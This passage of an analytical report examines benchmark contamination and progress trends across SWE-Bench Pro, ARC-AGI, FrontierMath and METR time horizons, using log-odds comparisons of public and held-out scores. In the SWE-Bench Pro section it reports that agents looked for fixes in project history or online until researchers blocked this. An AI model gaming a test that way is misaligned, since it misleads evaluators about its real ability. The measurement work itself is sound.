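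Fresh tasks may also overstate the abilities of newer models. Badertdinov and colleagues published 21,336 training tasks made with the same pipeline as the test tasks, and Badertdinov says that leading laboratories have used them for benchmark-targeted training. By June 2026 the team had also publicly released 860 of the test tasks in monthly batches (Andriushchenko, 2026, *swe-rebench/swe-rebench-leaderboard*).

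SWE-bench-Live is a second rolling test in the same format, also based on recent GitHub issues. Its best score in 2025 was 19.3%, while the best on LiveCodeBench at the time was 80.2%. Both tests use dates to guard against leaks, so contamination can't account for the gap of 2.8 log-odds between them. Repairing a whole project is harder than solving a contest puzzle, and of the two tests, only LiveCodeBench had results for reasoning models. A top score from one date also doesn't give a rate of progress to compare with SWE-bench Verified's.

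### SWE-Bench Pro and its private parts

When OpenAI withdrew SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro, from the data company Scale AI. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,865 tasks in three parts. The public part has 731 tasks from 11 open-source projects. The commercial part has 276 tasks from 18 private codebases bought from startups, and Scale AI publishes only the scores on them. The held-out part has 858 tasks from 12 other open-source projects, which Scale AI is saving for later checks on overfitting.

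SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are larger than those in SWE-bench Verified, where 161 of the 500 need a change of only one or two lines. Its reference solutions average 107 lines across four files. People also added written requirements and the function names that the tests expect, so that the tests would not reject valid fixes.

The open-source projects in SWE-Bench Pro use copyleft licences such as the GPL, which require anyone who distributes modified code to share it on the same terms. Deng and colleagues therefore expect commercial developers to keep such code out of their training data. This seems to work only partly, since OpenAI ran its recall probe on the public tasks and found some contamination, though much less than in SWE-bench Verified. No model reproduced a complete fix.

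At launch, the best models scored about 23% on the public part of Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, against more than 70% on SWE-bench Verified. The best reported score then rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, a gain of 2.6 log-odds, or 3.9 a year. This rate overstates progress because the starting point is too low. In the paper by Deng and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4, which came out before the benchmark, scores 42.7%. Some of the paper's runs had a spending limit of two dollars a task, which probably explains the lower launch scores. Counting from 42.7%, the gain is about 2.5 log-odds a year.

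The end point has problems too. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research non-profit, reports tests of several models in a single command-line harness. GPT-5.4 scored 50.5% in that harness, 54.7% in OpenAI's own Codex harness and 57.7% in OpenAI's announcement. The gap between the lowest and highest scores is 0.29 log-odds, more than two months of progress at 1.5 log-odds a year. Claude Opus 4.6 scored higher in the common harness (56.7%) than in Anthropic's report (53.4%), so developers' figures are not always too high. CAIS also found agents looking for the fix in the project's history or on the network, and blocked both.

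In July 2026 OpenAI reported that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken. If the tests for those tasks always reject correct fixes, an uncontaminated model could score no more than about 70%, and a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least about a third of the broken tasks. Some broken tests may instead accept wrong fixes, which would raise scores. The trend above 70% can't be interpreted until someone reports scores on only the tasks that aren't broken.

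The code in the commercial part was never online, so scores on it could show how much of the public rise was genuine. These scores are far lower. GPT-5 at high effort solved 41.8% of the public tasks and 15.7% of the commercial ones, a gap of 1.35 log-odds. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 42.7% and 9.1%, a gap of 2.0. Deng and colleagues attribute the gap to the difficulty of company codebases. It is unclear whether both parts ran under the same spending limit. Measured against the launch scores of about 23% on the public tasks, GPT-5's gap would be only 0.5.

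The commercial scores do give one trend from before the launch, because the researchers ran older and newer models on the same tasks. OpenAI's GPT-4o, from May 2024, solved 3.6%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, from August 2025, solved 17.8%. That is a rise of 1.4 log-odds a year, with a sampling error of about 0.3 because GPT-4o solved only ten tasks. Anthropic's models rose at the same rate on SWE-bench Verified when dated by release. There is therefore no sign of a flatter trend on private code over that period, although the two rates come from different models and partly different months.

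It is not known whether scores on the commercial and held-out parts rose as much as public scores during the eight months of rapid gains. The paper reports one round of commercial scores and none for the held-out part. Measuring a trend would require testing later models on the same tasks under the same limits. If the best commercial score had risen as much as the public one, it would have gone from 17.8% to about 74%, or to about 54% using the corrected starting point.

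A later result on private company code is well below both figures. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) covers ten tasks from codebases that the firm licensed from companies. The best score in September 2026 was 38.8%, from Claude Fable 5.1 running in Claude Code. With only ten tasks, the margin of error is up to 15 points, and the tasks may be harder than Scale AI's. The result therefore can't replace a second round of testing on the commercial part of Scale AI's benchmark.

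## Open and held-out parts of ARC-AGI and FrontierMath

SWE-Bench Pro's hidden parts have had only one round of published scores, but the owners of ARC-AGI and FrontierMath have tested a series of models on both the open and hidden parts of their benchmarks. The two parts share a format and a grader, and their difference in difficulty stays fixed until the owner changes the questions. If the gap between the two scores changes from one model to the next, a change in exposure to the questions is a plausible cause.

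### How ARC-AGI divides its tasks

On ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, a solver gets two attempts at each answer. ARC-AGI-1 has 400 public training tasks for learning the format, 400 public evaluation tasks and 100 semi-private ones. ARC-AGI-2 reuses those training tasks and adds 120 semi-private and 120 private tasks, according to Chollet and colleagues. In ARC-AGI-3, 25 of the 135 games are public.

When the ARC Prize Foundation sends semi-private tasks to commercial models, its policy is to require providers to agree not to retain the data. It leaves web search off because a search query could reveal a task. It also plans a new version of the benchmark roughly every year so that no hidden set stays in use for long.

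Programs entered in the annual ARC Prize competition run offline. The organisers rank them on semi-private tasks during the contest and on private tasks at the end. An offline program can't have seen either set, so the difference between its two scores shows how much the sets differ in difficulty. The organisers could then run an open-weight model on both sets. If the model's semi-private score exceeded its private score by more than that difference, the semi-private tasks had probably leaked into its training data.

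Scores have risen even on the fully private tasks. By December 2024, a large ensemble of competition programs had reached 81% on the private set of ARC-AGI-1, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). The best entry on ARC-AGI-2's private set reached 24% in November 2025. Leaked private tasks could not have helped this entry, but its team, NVARC, made heavy use of synthetic puzzles, a form of benchmark-targeted training.

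### Public and semi-private scores of the same models

OpenAI's o3-preview, a reasoning model that the company never released in that form, was tested on both parts of ARC-AGI-1 in December 2024. The tests used two compute levels, with 6 or 1,024 sampled answers per task. For ARC-AGI-3, the Claude Opus 4.8 scores come from ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. The public score for GPT-5.6 Sol comes from OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*, and its semi-private score comes from the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge.

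| Model | Test | Public | Semi-private | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-preview, 6 samples (December 2024) | ARC-AGI-1 | 82.8% | 75.7% | 7.1 | 0.44 |
| o3-preview, 1,024 samples (December 2024) | ARC-AGI-1 | 91.5% | 87.5% | 4.0 | 0.43 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (mid-2026) | ARC-AGI-3 | 4.9% | 1.4% | 3.5 | 1.29 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (mid-2026) | ARC-AGI-3 | 13.3% | 7.8% | 5.5 | 0.60 |
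| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | ARC-AGI-2 | – | 90.4% | – | – |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | ARC-AGI-3 | – | 30.2% | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | ARC-AGI-3 | – | 62.7% | – | – |

The semi-private scores in the last three rows come from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which give no matching public percentages. But ARC Prize publishes the models' answers to public ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 tasks on Hugging Face, so researchers could calculate many of the missing public scores.

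OpenAI had trained o3-preview on 75% of the public training tasks. ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training, so nobody outside OpenAI could say how much it helped. It would have helped on both sets in the table, since neither contains the training tasks. The gap of 0.44 between the sets doesn't prove that the public evaluation tasks, which had been online for years, had leaked into its training data, because ARC Prize considers them easier than the semi-private tasks and the sampling error of the gap is about 0.27.

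### Why a narrowing gap could be a warning

On most benchmarks, a widening gap between public and hidden scores suggests that the public questions have leaked. ARC Prize also watches for a narrowing gap, because its public tasks are exposed from the start. If semi-private scores begin to catch up with public scores, the semi-private set may have leaked or developers may have overfitted to it.

Using the earlier notation, with d for the extra difficulty of the semi-private tasks and b for the inflation on each set, the gap in log-odds is

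gap = d + b(public) − b(semi-private)

A leak of semi-private tasks inflates scores on the semi-private set, which narrows the gap with public-set scores. A constant gap doesn't rule out a leak, because inflation could be growing equally fast on both sets.

The gap between public and semi-private scores also has to be measured in log-odds, because the difference in points shrinks as scores approach 100%. When o3-preview went from 6 samples per task to 1,024, its gap fell from 7.1 points to 4.0 but stayed at about 0.43 in log-odds. The model and its training data were the same, so the narrowing came entirely from the 100% ceiling. Claude Opus 5 now scores 97.5% on the semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-1. With the same gap of 0.43 log-odds, it would score 98.4% on the public tasks, less than one point more. The gap in points would therefore narrow in the way ARC Prize warns about even if no tasks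 had leaked.

ARC Prize also uses the gap to check open-source programs that researchers submit. It accepts a new score only if the public and semi-private results differ by no more than 10 points on ARC-AGI-1, 3 on ARC-AGI-2 or 15 on ARC-AGI-3. The 3-point limit is strict for a set of 120 tasks. At a score of 50%, the choice of tasks alone gives a standard error of 4.6 points, so scores on two equally hard sets would differ by more than 3 points at least half the time unless ARC Prize had matched the sets closely. The limits also exclude programs with larger gaps from the verified record, so readers can't use that record to tell how common such gaps are.

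The two pairs of scores from ARC-AGI-3 are not enough to show whether the gap between public and held-out results is changing. From Opus 4.8 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the gap widened from 3.5 to 5.5 points but halved in log-odds. Log-odds are a rough scale here because the score also rewards using few actions. The public set has only 25 games, so Opus 4.8's score of 4.9% on it equals little more than one game played perfectly. The two models also came out within months of each other.

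ARC Prize has made conflicting statements about which part of ARC-AGI-3 is harder. In its post on Opus 4.8, it wrote that it had intentionally made the public games easier, which agrees with the benchmark's technical paper and with both pairs in the table. In its current testing policy, it describes the public games as harder and expects semi-private scores to be higher. This may be a mistake. But if the policy reflects the results of newer models, the gap has reversed, which by ARC Prize's own reasoning would be a reason to suspect the semi-private set. Publishing the public scores of Opus 5 and Astra would settle whether the gap has reversed.

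Any such comparison also needs the same harness for both scores, because the harness can affect scores more than the difference between the sets does. The official ARC-AGI-3 harness discarded a model's private reasoning between moves and cut off the oldest part of long histories. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history instead, GPT-5.6 Sol's public score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, or 1.4 log-odds. Comparing 38.3% with the semi-private score of 7.8% would give a gap of 2.0 log-odds, most of it due to the harness.

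The effect was even larger for Astra, which scored 62.7% on the semi-private games with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's own memory features. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepts general settings that any customer can use, but not harnesses built for the benchmark. He acknowledges that this may make comparisons between providers unequal.

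### The semi-private trend

The best ARC-AGI-2 score on the semi-private tasks rose from 3.0% in May 2025 to 84.6% in February 2026. The November score below is from Claude Opus 4.5 and appears in ARC Prize (2025). The July score is from Opus 5.

| Date | Best score | Log-odds | Slope since previous row, a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 3.0% | −3.48 | – |
| November 2025 | 37.6% | −0.51 | 5.6 |
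| February 2026 | 84.6% | 1.70 | about 10 |
| July 2026 | 90.4% | 2.24 | 1.2 |

Between May and February the slope was about 7 log-odds a year, several times steeper than on most of the public tests in the previous sections. There's AI For That's *ARC-AGI-2* lists some results in between, including 54.2% for GPT-5.2 Pro in December and 69.2% for Claude Opus 4.6 in early February. It also lists 85.0% for GPT-5.5 in April, barely above the February record of 84.6%, which it omits. Its figures are mostly the developers' own.

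Progress on ARC-AGI-1 followed a similar pattern. The best score rose from 5% with GPT-4o in May 2024 to 75.7% with o3-preview that December, also about 7 log-odds a year. The rate was then 1.6 log-odds a year between o3-preview and Opus 5, which scored 97.5%. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 have risen faster still. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives GPT-5.5 a score of 0.43%, and Astra reached 62.7% with the standard harness less than five months after GPT-5.5's release.

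A steady rise in general capability would not produce such bursts on one test after another. Extra computing power explains some of them. Going from 6 samples to 1,024 raised o3-preview's semi-private score by 0.81 log-odds but took 172 times as much computing power. A program by the company Poetiq, which has Gemini 3 Pro repeatedly check and revise its answers, raised the model's ARC-AGI-2 score from 31% to 54% (0.96 log-odds) and the cost per task from $0.81 to about $31. These gains are small compared with the 5.2 log-odds gain between May and February.

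Practice on the format is the other likely cause. Chollet and colleagues believe it has affected both older versions of ARC-AGI, though their only direct evidence is still the colour names that Gemini 3 Deep Think used unprompted. A burst may mark when developers began to train for the task, as in the equal-practice experiment described earlier.

Another check is to test systems that cannot have learned ARC puzzles from the web. CompressARC, a network with 76,000 parameters, learns each puzzle from scratch with no other training data. It solves about 20% of ARC-AGI-1 and 4% of ARC-AGI-2, a difference of 1.8 log-odds. The Tiny Recursive Model, which has 7 million parameters, scores 45% and 8%, a difference of 2.2. For Opus 5 the difference is only 1.4.

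In 2025 the difference was much larger for the leading models. In May the best of them scored 3.0% on ARC-AGI-2, a few months after o3-preview had scored at least 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1. The difference is about 4.6 log-odds, though it compares different models, and the o3 that OpenAI released was not the preview. A large drop on the new version would be expected if much of the skill on ARC-AGI-1 came from practice on that particular test. The later recovery could reflect either renewed practice or a real improvement in reasoning. The tiny networks' results can't distinguish these explanations, because the networks learn in a very different way and score near the bottom of the scale.

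The ARC-AGI results therefore don't support the idea that scores on hidden questions have stayed flat. They also don't show that hidden and public scores have risen at the same rate, because the foundation's reports don't include a series of paired scores across release dates.

### Which FrontierMath problems OpenAI can see

FrontierMath divides its problems by difficulty into Tiers 1–3, which run from undergraduate level to early research, and Tier 4, which is research-level. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* sets out who had access to what in the original version, excluding 12 problems that are public:

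| Part | Problems | Statements OpenAI has | Solutions OpenAI has | What Epoch AI withholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 290 | 290 | 237 | 53 solutions |
| Tier 4 | 48 | 28 | 28 | 20 statements and their solutions |

OpenAI has seen every problem in Tiers 1–3, so comparing scores on the held-out problems with scores on the rest can show only the effect of having the solutions. The same comparison in Tier 4 can show the effect of having the problems at all.

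Epoch AI says that OpenAI agreed verbally not to train on the FrontierMath problems. Commenters in the LessWrong thread *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* wanted a written commitment, which would carry more legal risk for OpenAI if someone showed that it had broken it.

The withheld Tier 4 problems are semi-private. To test an OpenAI model, Epoch AI has to send it every problem statement, and it entered them by hand on the ChatGPT website when it tested GPT-5.2 Pro. OpenAI could therefore have had a copy of the 20 withheld statements, though not the solutions, since the first such test. Epoch AI can avoid sending the statements to a model's developer if the model is open-weight. It ran DeepSeek-V3.2 on another company's servers for data security, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*.

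### Did OpenAI's models do better on the problems it had?

On FrontierMath Tier 4, OpenAI's models did worse on the visible problems than on the withheld ones. If OpenAI had trained on the visible problems, its models should have done better on them. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports the split for GPT-5.2 Pro, and its *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports the split for GPT-5 Pro, combined over two runs.

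| Model | Visible (28) | Withheld (20) | Visible minus withheld, log-odds | Fisher's exact test, p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | 3 (11%) | 5 (25%) | −1.0 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 5 (18%) | 10 (50%) | −1.5 | 0.027 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 7 (25%) | 11 (55%) | −1.3 | 0.068 |

Fisher's exact test, which gives the p-values calculated here, suits small counts like these. It takes the total as given and asks how often chance alone would divide it so unevenly. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 of the 48 problems. If its success had nothing to do with which part a problem was in, about 6 of the 15 should be withheld ones. The probability that exactly 10 are is

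C(20,10) × C(28,5) / C(48,15) = 0.017

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k problems out of n. Adding the probabilities of all divisions that are at least as unlikely, in either direction, gives p = 0.027.

Epoch AI concluded that there was no evidence of overfitting. That is fair, because GPT-5.2 Pro did significantly better, by the usual 5% standard, on the problems OpenAI had not been given. No plausible form of cheating would produce that difference, so probably either the withheld problems are easier or the difference is due to chance. The result for GPT-5.4 Pro adds little independent evidence, because the two models must have solved at least 13 of the same problems. GPT-5.2 Pro had solved 15 and GPT-5.4 Pro 18, out of only 20 of the 48 problems that any model had solved by then.

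On Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI has and 42% of the rest. The difference is 0.4 log-odds, about the size of the inflation found in GPQA and in the fine-tuning experiment described earlier. But OpenAI lacks the solutions to only 53 problems, so the difference has a standard error of 0.3 and p is about 0.2. Epoch AI called neither of the model's two splits statistically significant.

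### How little twenty problems can detect

Suppose GPT-5.4 Pro had again solved 18 Tier 4 problems but had done better on the visible ones. Fisher's test would have given a p-value below 0.05 only if the model had solved at least 14 of the 28 visible problems and at most 4 of the 20 withheld ones, or 50% against 20%. That gap is 1.4 log-odds, or 11 months of progress at 1.5 log-odds a year. Solving 13 and 5 would have given p = 0.23.

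With 28 problems in one part and 20 in the other, and scores around 40%, the standard error of the gap is about 0.6, so the test would detect an inflation of 0.4 at most about one time in ten. Detecting it four times in five would take roughly 400 problems in each part, more than the entire benchmark contains.

Results also vary between runs. GPT-5 Pro solved six Tier 4 problems in each of two runs, but only four were the same, so it solved eight in total. On Tiers 1–3, GPT-5 solved 29% of problems in a single run and 46% at least once in 32 runs, according to Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*. Repeating the runs would reduce this noise but would not make up for having only 20 problems.

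### Unequal difficulty can give either sign

Even a significant gap would be hard to interpret, because the parts may differ in difficulty. If inflation is b and the visible problems are harder by d, the measured gap is b − d. For GPT-5.2 Pro the gap is −1.5, which is equally consistent with no inflation and visible problems that are harder by 1.5, or with inflation of 0.4 and visible problems that are harder by 1.9. The positive gap on Tiers 1–3 could also come from slightly easier visible problems and no inflation.

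Faulty problems can have the same effect as difficult ones. Epoch AI later corrected or removed 19 of the 50 Tier 4 problems. Suppose that 14 of the visible problems and 4 of the withheld ones had faults that made them impossible to get right. Then GPT-5.2 Pro would have solved 5 of the 14 sound visible problems and 10 of the 16 sound withheld ones, and the gap would shrink from −1.5 to −1.1 log-odds.

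Comparison with other developers' models would solve most of this problem. Anthropic and Google have no access to either part, so any gap between their models' scores on the two parts must come from difficulty or chance. Subtracting that gap from the gap for OpenAI's models would leave the inflation. Part of the sampling error would also cancel, because all the models face the same problems. The three posts that report separate scores for the two parts do so only for OpenAI's models, though Epoch AI has the results for the others.

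The change in the gap from one OpenAI model to another is also easier to interpret than the gap's size, because d cancels. The gap was −1.0 for GPT-5 Pro, −1.5 for GPT-5.2 Pro and −1.3 for GPT-5.4 Pro, with no clear direction. GPT-5.4 Pro solved two more visible problems and one more withheld problem than GPT-5.2 Pro. One problem more or less moves the gap by about 0.2 log-odds, which is nearly the whole change between those two models.

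The three models also ran under different conditions. Epoch AI typed the problems into the web app for GPT-5.2 Pro and for one of GPT-5 Pro's runs. It tested GPT-5 Pro before fixing two Tier 4 problems in January 2026, one of which should have added to that model's score. The web app allowed GPT-5 Pro to search the internet. Epoch AI considers this legitimate because the problems are not online, but a search can find a shortcut to solving a withheld problem. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one problem that no model had solved before, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that the problem's author hadn't known about.

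### The corrected problems of June 2026

In May 2026 an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to Epoch AI's page *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. Human review found them in 42%. Epoch AI corrected 123 problems in Tiers 1–3 and 12 in Tier 4, and removed another 12. The new version has 338 problems, 43 of them in Tier 4.

Correcting FrontierMath raised scores across the board but left the rankings broadly similar, according to Epoch AI's posts as copied in Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. Any trend line that joins scores from the old problem set to those from the new one is therefore too steep, which affects forecasts of FrontierMath scores.

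The correction is also a rough test for memorisation. If OpenAI's models had memorised the old answer keys, wrong answers included, they would have lost points when Epoch AI fixed the keys, while other developers' models gained. A large effect should have changed the rankings, but a small one could easily have gone unnoticed, particularly since some of the faults were in the problem statements rather than the answers.

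The strongest evidence that access matters little is the progress of developers without it. Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on the corrected Tier 4, against about 75% for GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. Anthropic's Opus 4.5, from November 2025, had scored below 10%. Anthropic had seen only the public examples, yet its score rose by at least 4.2 log-odds in about half a year. Even if the lower score comes from the old set and the true rise is somewhat smaller, OpenAI's access cannot explain it.

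Epoch AI's page for the corrected set gives no split between public and non-public problems, and the reported scores of Fable 5, GPT-5.5 and Astra cover all of Tier 4. A split could still be informative for Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, which missed roughly five and ten, respectively, of the 41 non-public problems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98%, which corresponds to a single miss, so no statistical test could show whether the model had an advantage on either part.

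## Trend lines and lags compared across many benchmarks

The withheld part of FrontierMath's Tier 4 has only 20 problems, and ARC Prize has published few pairs of public and semi-private scores. Researchers can get more evidence by putting many tasks or tests on one scale, such as how long a task takes a skilled person, or how many months one group of models needs to reach a level that another group has already reached.

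### The same measure on two sets of tasks

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, measures models by their time horizon. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, define this as the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. They assembled 170 tasks and timed professionals on most of them. A short one is to pick the shell script out of four file names (3 seconds), and a long one is to speed up a stock-trading simulator with custom graphics-chip code (8 hours). They then ran each model about eight times on each task and fitted

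L = α(log h − log t)

where L is the log-odds of success, t is the human time for the task and h is the model's time horizon. This is the earlier formula with log h as the capability and log t as the difficulty, except that α now belongs to the model instead of the test. When a task's length equals the horizon, L is zero and the model succeeds half the time.

The horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025, doubling every 207 days on average (95% confidence interval 166 to 240). Kwa and colleagues trust this growth rate more than any single model's horizon, because if their tasks happen to be easy for AI, every model's horizon is too long but the doubling time stays the same.

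Most of the tasks longer than a minute come from HCAST, which METR keeps mostly unpublished so that developers don't train on it. But METR ran the models through the Anthropic and OpenAI APIs, so the tasks are only semi-private.

Kwa and colleagues also applied their method to a fully public test, SWE-bench Verified. For models from 2024, the time horizon doubled about every 70 days on SWE-bench Verified and every 143 days on METR's own tasks. At those rates, the horizon would grow about 37-fold in a year on SWE-bench Verified and 6-fold on METR's tasks. Scores on the public test that were increasingly inflated over time would produce this gap.

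### Why the annotators' times matter

Kwa and colleagues suspect the human times instead. Their times for SWE-bench Verified came from annotators, who had estimated how long each fix would take an engineer with a few hours' experience of the code. The annotators chose from four ranges, the shortest being "under 15 minutes". Kwa and colleagues turned each range into one number, using 3.9 minutes for the shortest and 120 minutes for the range from one to four hours.

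Contractors then attempted six of the tasks. The four "under 15 minutes" tasks took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, with a geometric mean of 32.9, so the annotators had underestimated the time they would take about eightfold. The two tasks from the longer range averaged 131.6 minutes, close to the estimate.

An error that multiplies every task's time by the same factor doesn't change the doubling time, but one that underestimates the times of only the easy tasks makes the trend too steep. Weak models succeed mainly on easy tasks, so their time horizons come out far too short, while those of stronger models are about right.

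The measured times allow a rough correction. From the easy range to the harder one, the annotators' times grow by a factor of 31 and the contractors' times by a factor of 4, which is 0.40 times as many doublings. If that ratio holds across the whole test, the doubling time of 70 days becomes about 173 days. The table applies this correction to the six models that Kwa and colleagues compared, in order of release.

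| Model | Horizon on METR's tasks | SWE-bench Verified, annotators' times | SWE-bench Verified, corrected | Corrected horizon divided by METR's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.6 min | 1.2 min | 20 min | 2.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 6.4 min | 0.8 min | 18 min | 2.7 |
| GPT-4o | 9.2 min | 6.0 min | 39 min | 4.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 18.2 min | 5.9 min | 39 min | 2.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 29.0 min | 16.9 min | 60 min | 2.1 |
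| o1 | 39.2 min | 51.2 min | 93 min | 2.4 |

After the correction, the two trends run roughly parallel. Horizons on the public test, SWE-bench Verified, are about 2.4 times as long, and the ratio does not steadily rise or fall. At 143 days per doubling, that is a lead of six months. Constant inflation on SWE-bench Verified would explain this lead, but so would easier tasks or better agent software behind the SWE-bench results, which Kwa and colleagues took from the benchmark's own repository.

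The correction is very uncertain because it relies on four easy tasks with very different times. Moving their average by one standard error in either direction changes the corrected doubling time to 125 or 280 days. Still, the annotators' error is large enough to explain the whole difference between 70 and 143 days, so the difference is not evidence that inflation grew.

Kwa and colleagues also tested three models on a few recent issues from one of METR's code projects, which the models can't have seen in training. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix these issues as the code's maintainers. The models did about as well as expected from their time horizons when task length was based on the contractors' times, but worse than expected when it was based on the maintainers' times. A time horizon therefore depends heavily on whose working times are used to measure task length, even when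 no task has leaked.

### METR's current doubling time

In January 2026 METR replaced its original tasks with a larger set but kept the same method, according to its tracker page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The forum summary *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1* reports that the switch shortened the estimated doubling time for models since 2023 by a fifth, from 165 days to 131. Claude Opus 4.5's estimated horizon rose from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes.

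METR's January announcement gave a doubling time of 89 days for the time horizons of models released since 2024. METR had already suggested in 2025 that progress was speeding up, but that estimate rested on only six data points, according to *METR time horizons now 10x year*. Progress on METR's largely unpublished tasks is now not far from the pace that first made SWE-bench Verified look inflated. SWE-bench Verified can no longer provide a comparable figure because the best models have nearly reached its maximum score.

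The timing error in SWE-bench Verified raises the question of whether METR's own human times are accurate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the trend allowing for failed human attempts, small numbers of attempts and tasks whose times are only estimates. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but counting failed attempts lengthened the horizons themselves by 28 to 47%.

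METR's data did not allow a test for one other possible bias. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger professionals, the times for those tasks would be too short compared with those for easier tasks. This error would vary with difficulty, as the one in SWE-bench Verified did, and could change the doubling time.

### A doubling is not always the same step

Even perfectly measured times would leave another problem. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of a task's length makes it harder for an AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and let the data determine the relationship, using METR's published results for 228 tasks and 26 models. In the notation used here, they fitted

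L = α(C − f(log t))

where C is the model's ability and f is a curve that converts human time into difficulty for an AI. METR's formula is the special case in which f is a straight line.

The fitted curve is close to straight for most task lengths but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 20-minute task is only slightly harder for a model than a 5-minute one. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and appear as equal steps on METR's chart.

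Nguyen and Fithian tested their curve by fitting it to four-fifths of the task families (groups of similar tasks) and predicting results on the rest. It did better than the straight line on all 12 accuracy measures, though many of the differences are within the margin of error. The improvement came mostly from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

Five of the six models in the table above have horizons between 6 and 29 minutes on METR's tasks, inside the flat stretch, where a small gain in ability greatly lengthens a model's horizon. A doubling time calculated only from 2024 models is therefore a poor measure of how fast ability grew. Comparing two such doubling times is even less reliable, because the two sets of tasks may be flat over different ranges of task length.

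Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. They plotted the abilities C directly, and after rescaling these were almost identical to METR's horizons (R² = 0.996). The straight line on METR's chart therefore tracks the growth in ability well, but the minutes on its axis are misleading in the middle of the range.

In their analysis, all runs of a model on a given task had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if runs were independent. This could be because the model memorised some solutions, or because it has certain skills and lacks others. Either way, eight runs on one task provide much less information than single runs on eight tasks.

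### How far open-weight models trail

Comparing groups of models by date doesn't require human completion times or assumptions about the shape of a difficulty curve. An analysis published in May 2026 compared open-weight models with closed ones, which users can reach only through the developer's servers. It covers 17 benchmarks, nine of them public, including GPQA, MMLU, GSM8K and Terminal-Bench. The analysts class the other eight as private, including FrontierMath, METR's time horizons and both older versions of ARC-AGI.

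The analysts set score thresholds for each benchmark, usually every five percentage points, and recorded when the first closed model and the first open-weight model passed each one. OpenAI's o1-preview, released on 12 September 2024, passed several thresholds that DeepSeek R1 passed on 20 January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. About 110 such crossings remained after their checks.

Each lag is assigned to the release date of the open-weight model, so it measures how far back one has to go to find closed models as good as the best open-weight models of that date. Assigning lags to the closed model's date would bias recent lags downwards, because it would leave out thresholds that no open-weight model has yet passed, and those have the longest lags.

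As of May 2026, open-weight models were 8 to 10 months behind on private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. On both kinds of benchmark, the lag was shortest around the release of DeepSeek R1 and has grown since. The analysts conclude that public benchmarks understate the lag by almost half but correctly show whether it is growing or shrinking, since the two sets share no tests and show the same trend.

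### What the two lags say about inflation

The difference between the lags can be converted into inflation. Suppose closed models improve at r log-odds a year and open-weight models follow the same line ℓ years later. If a test inflates the scores of closed models by b(closed) and those of open-weight models by b(open), then

measured lag = ℓ − ( b(open) − b(closed) ) / r

The lag looks shorter when open-weight scores are inflated and longer when closed scores are. At the midpoints of the ranges, it is four months shorter on public tests than on private ones. At 1.5 log-odds a year, this means that the inflation of open-weight scores relative to closed scores is about 0.5 log-odds greater on public tests than on private tests. That is close to the 0.36 to 0.43 log-odds that separate studies found for the effect of leaked questions. It also fits LiveCodeBench results, where open-weight models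 looked much closer to the frontier on a public coding test than on fresh problems.

The formula includes only the difference between the two groups' score inflation. If contamination raised the scores of open-weight and closed models by the same growing amount, every public trend would be too steep, but the lag would not change. The study therefore provides good evidence about which group gains more from public tests, but little about whether public trends overstate progress at the frontier.

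The growth of the lag indicates how the slopes compare. If the lag lengthens by three months in a year, open-weight models cover only nine months of the closed models' progress, so their slope is three-quarters as steep. The lag has grown on both kinds of test, so open-weight models have improved more slowly than closed ones on both. The inflation of open-weight models relative to closed ones has stayed constant if the private lag was always about four months longer than the public one, and has increased if the private lag was always nearly twice as long.

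### Other reasons for the longer private lag

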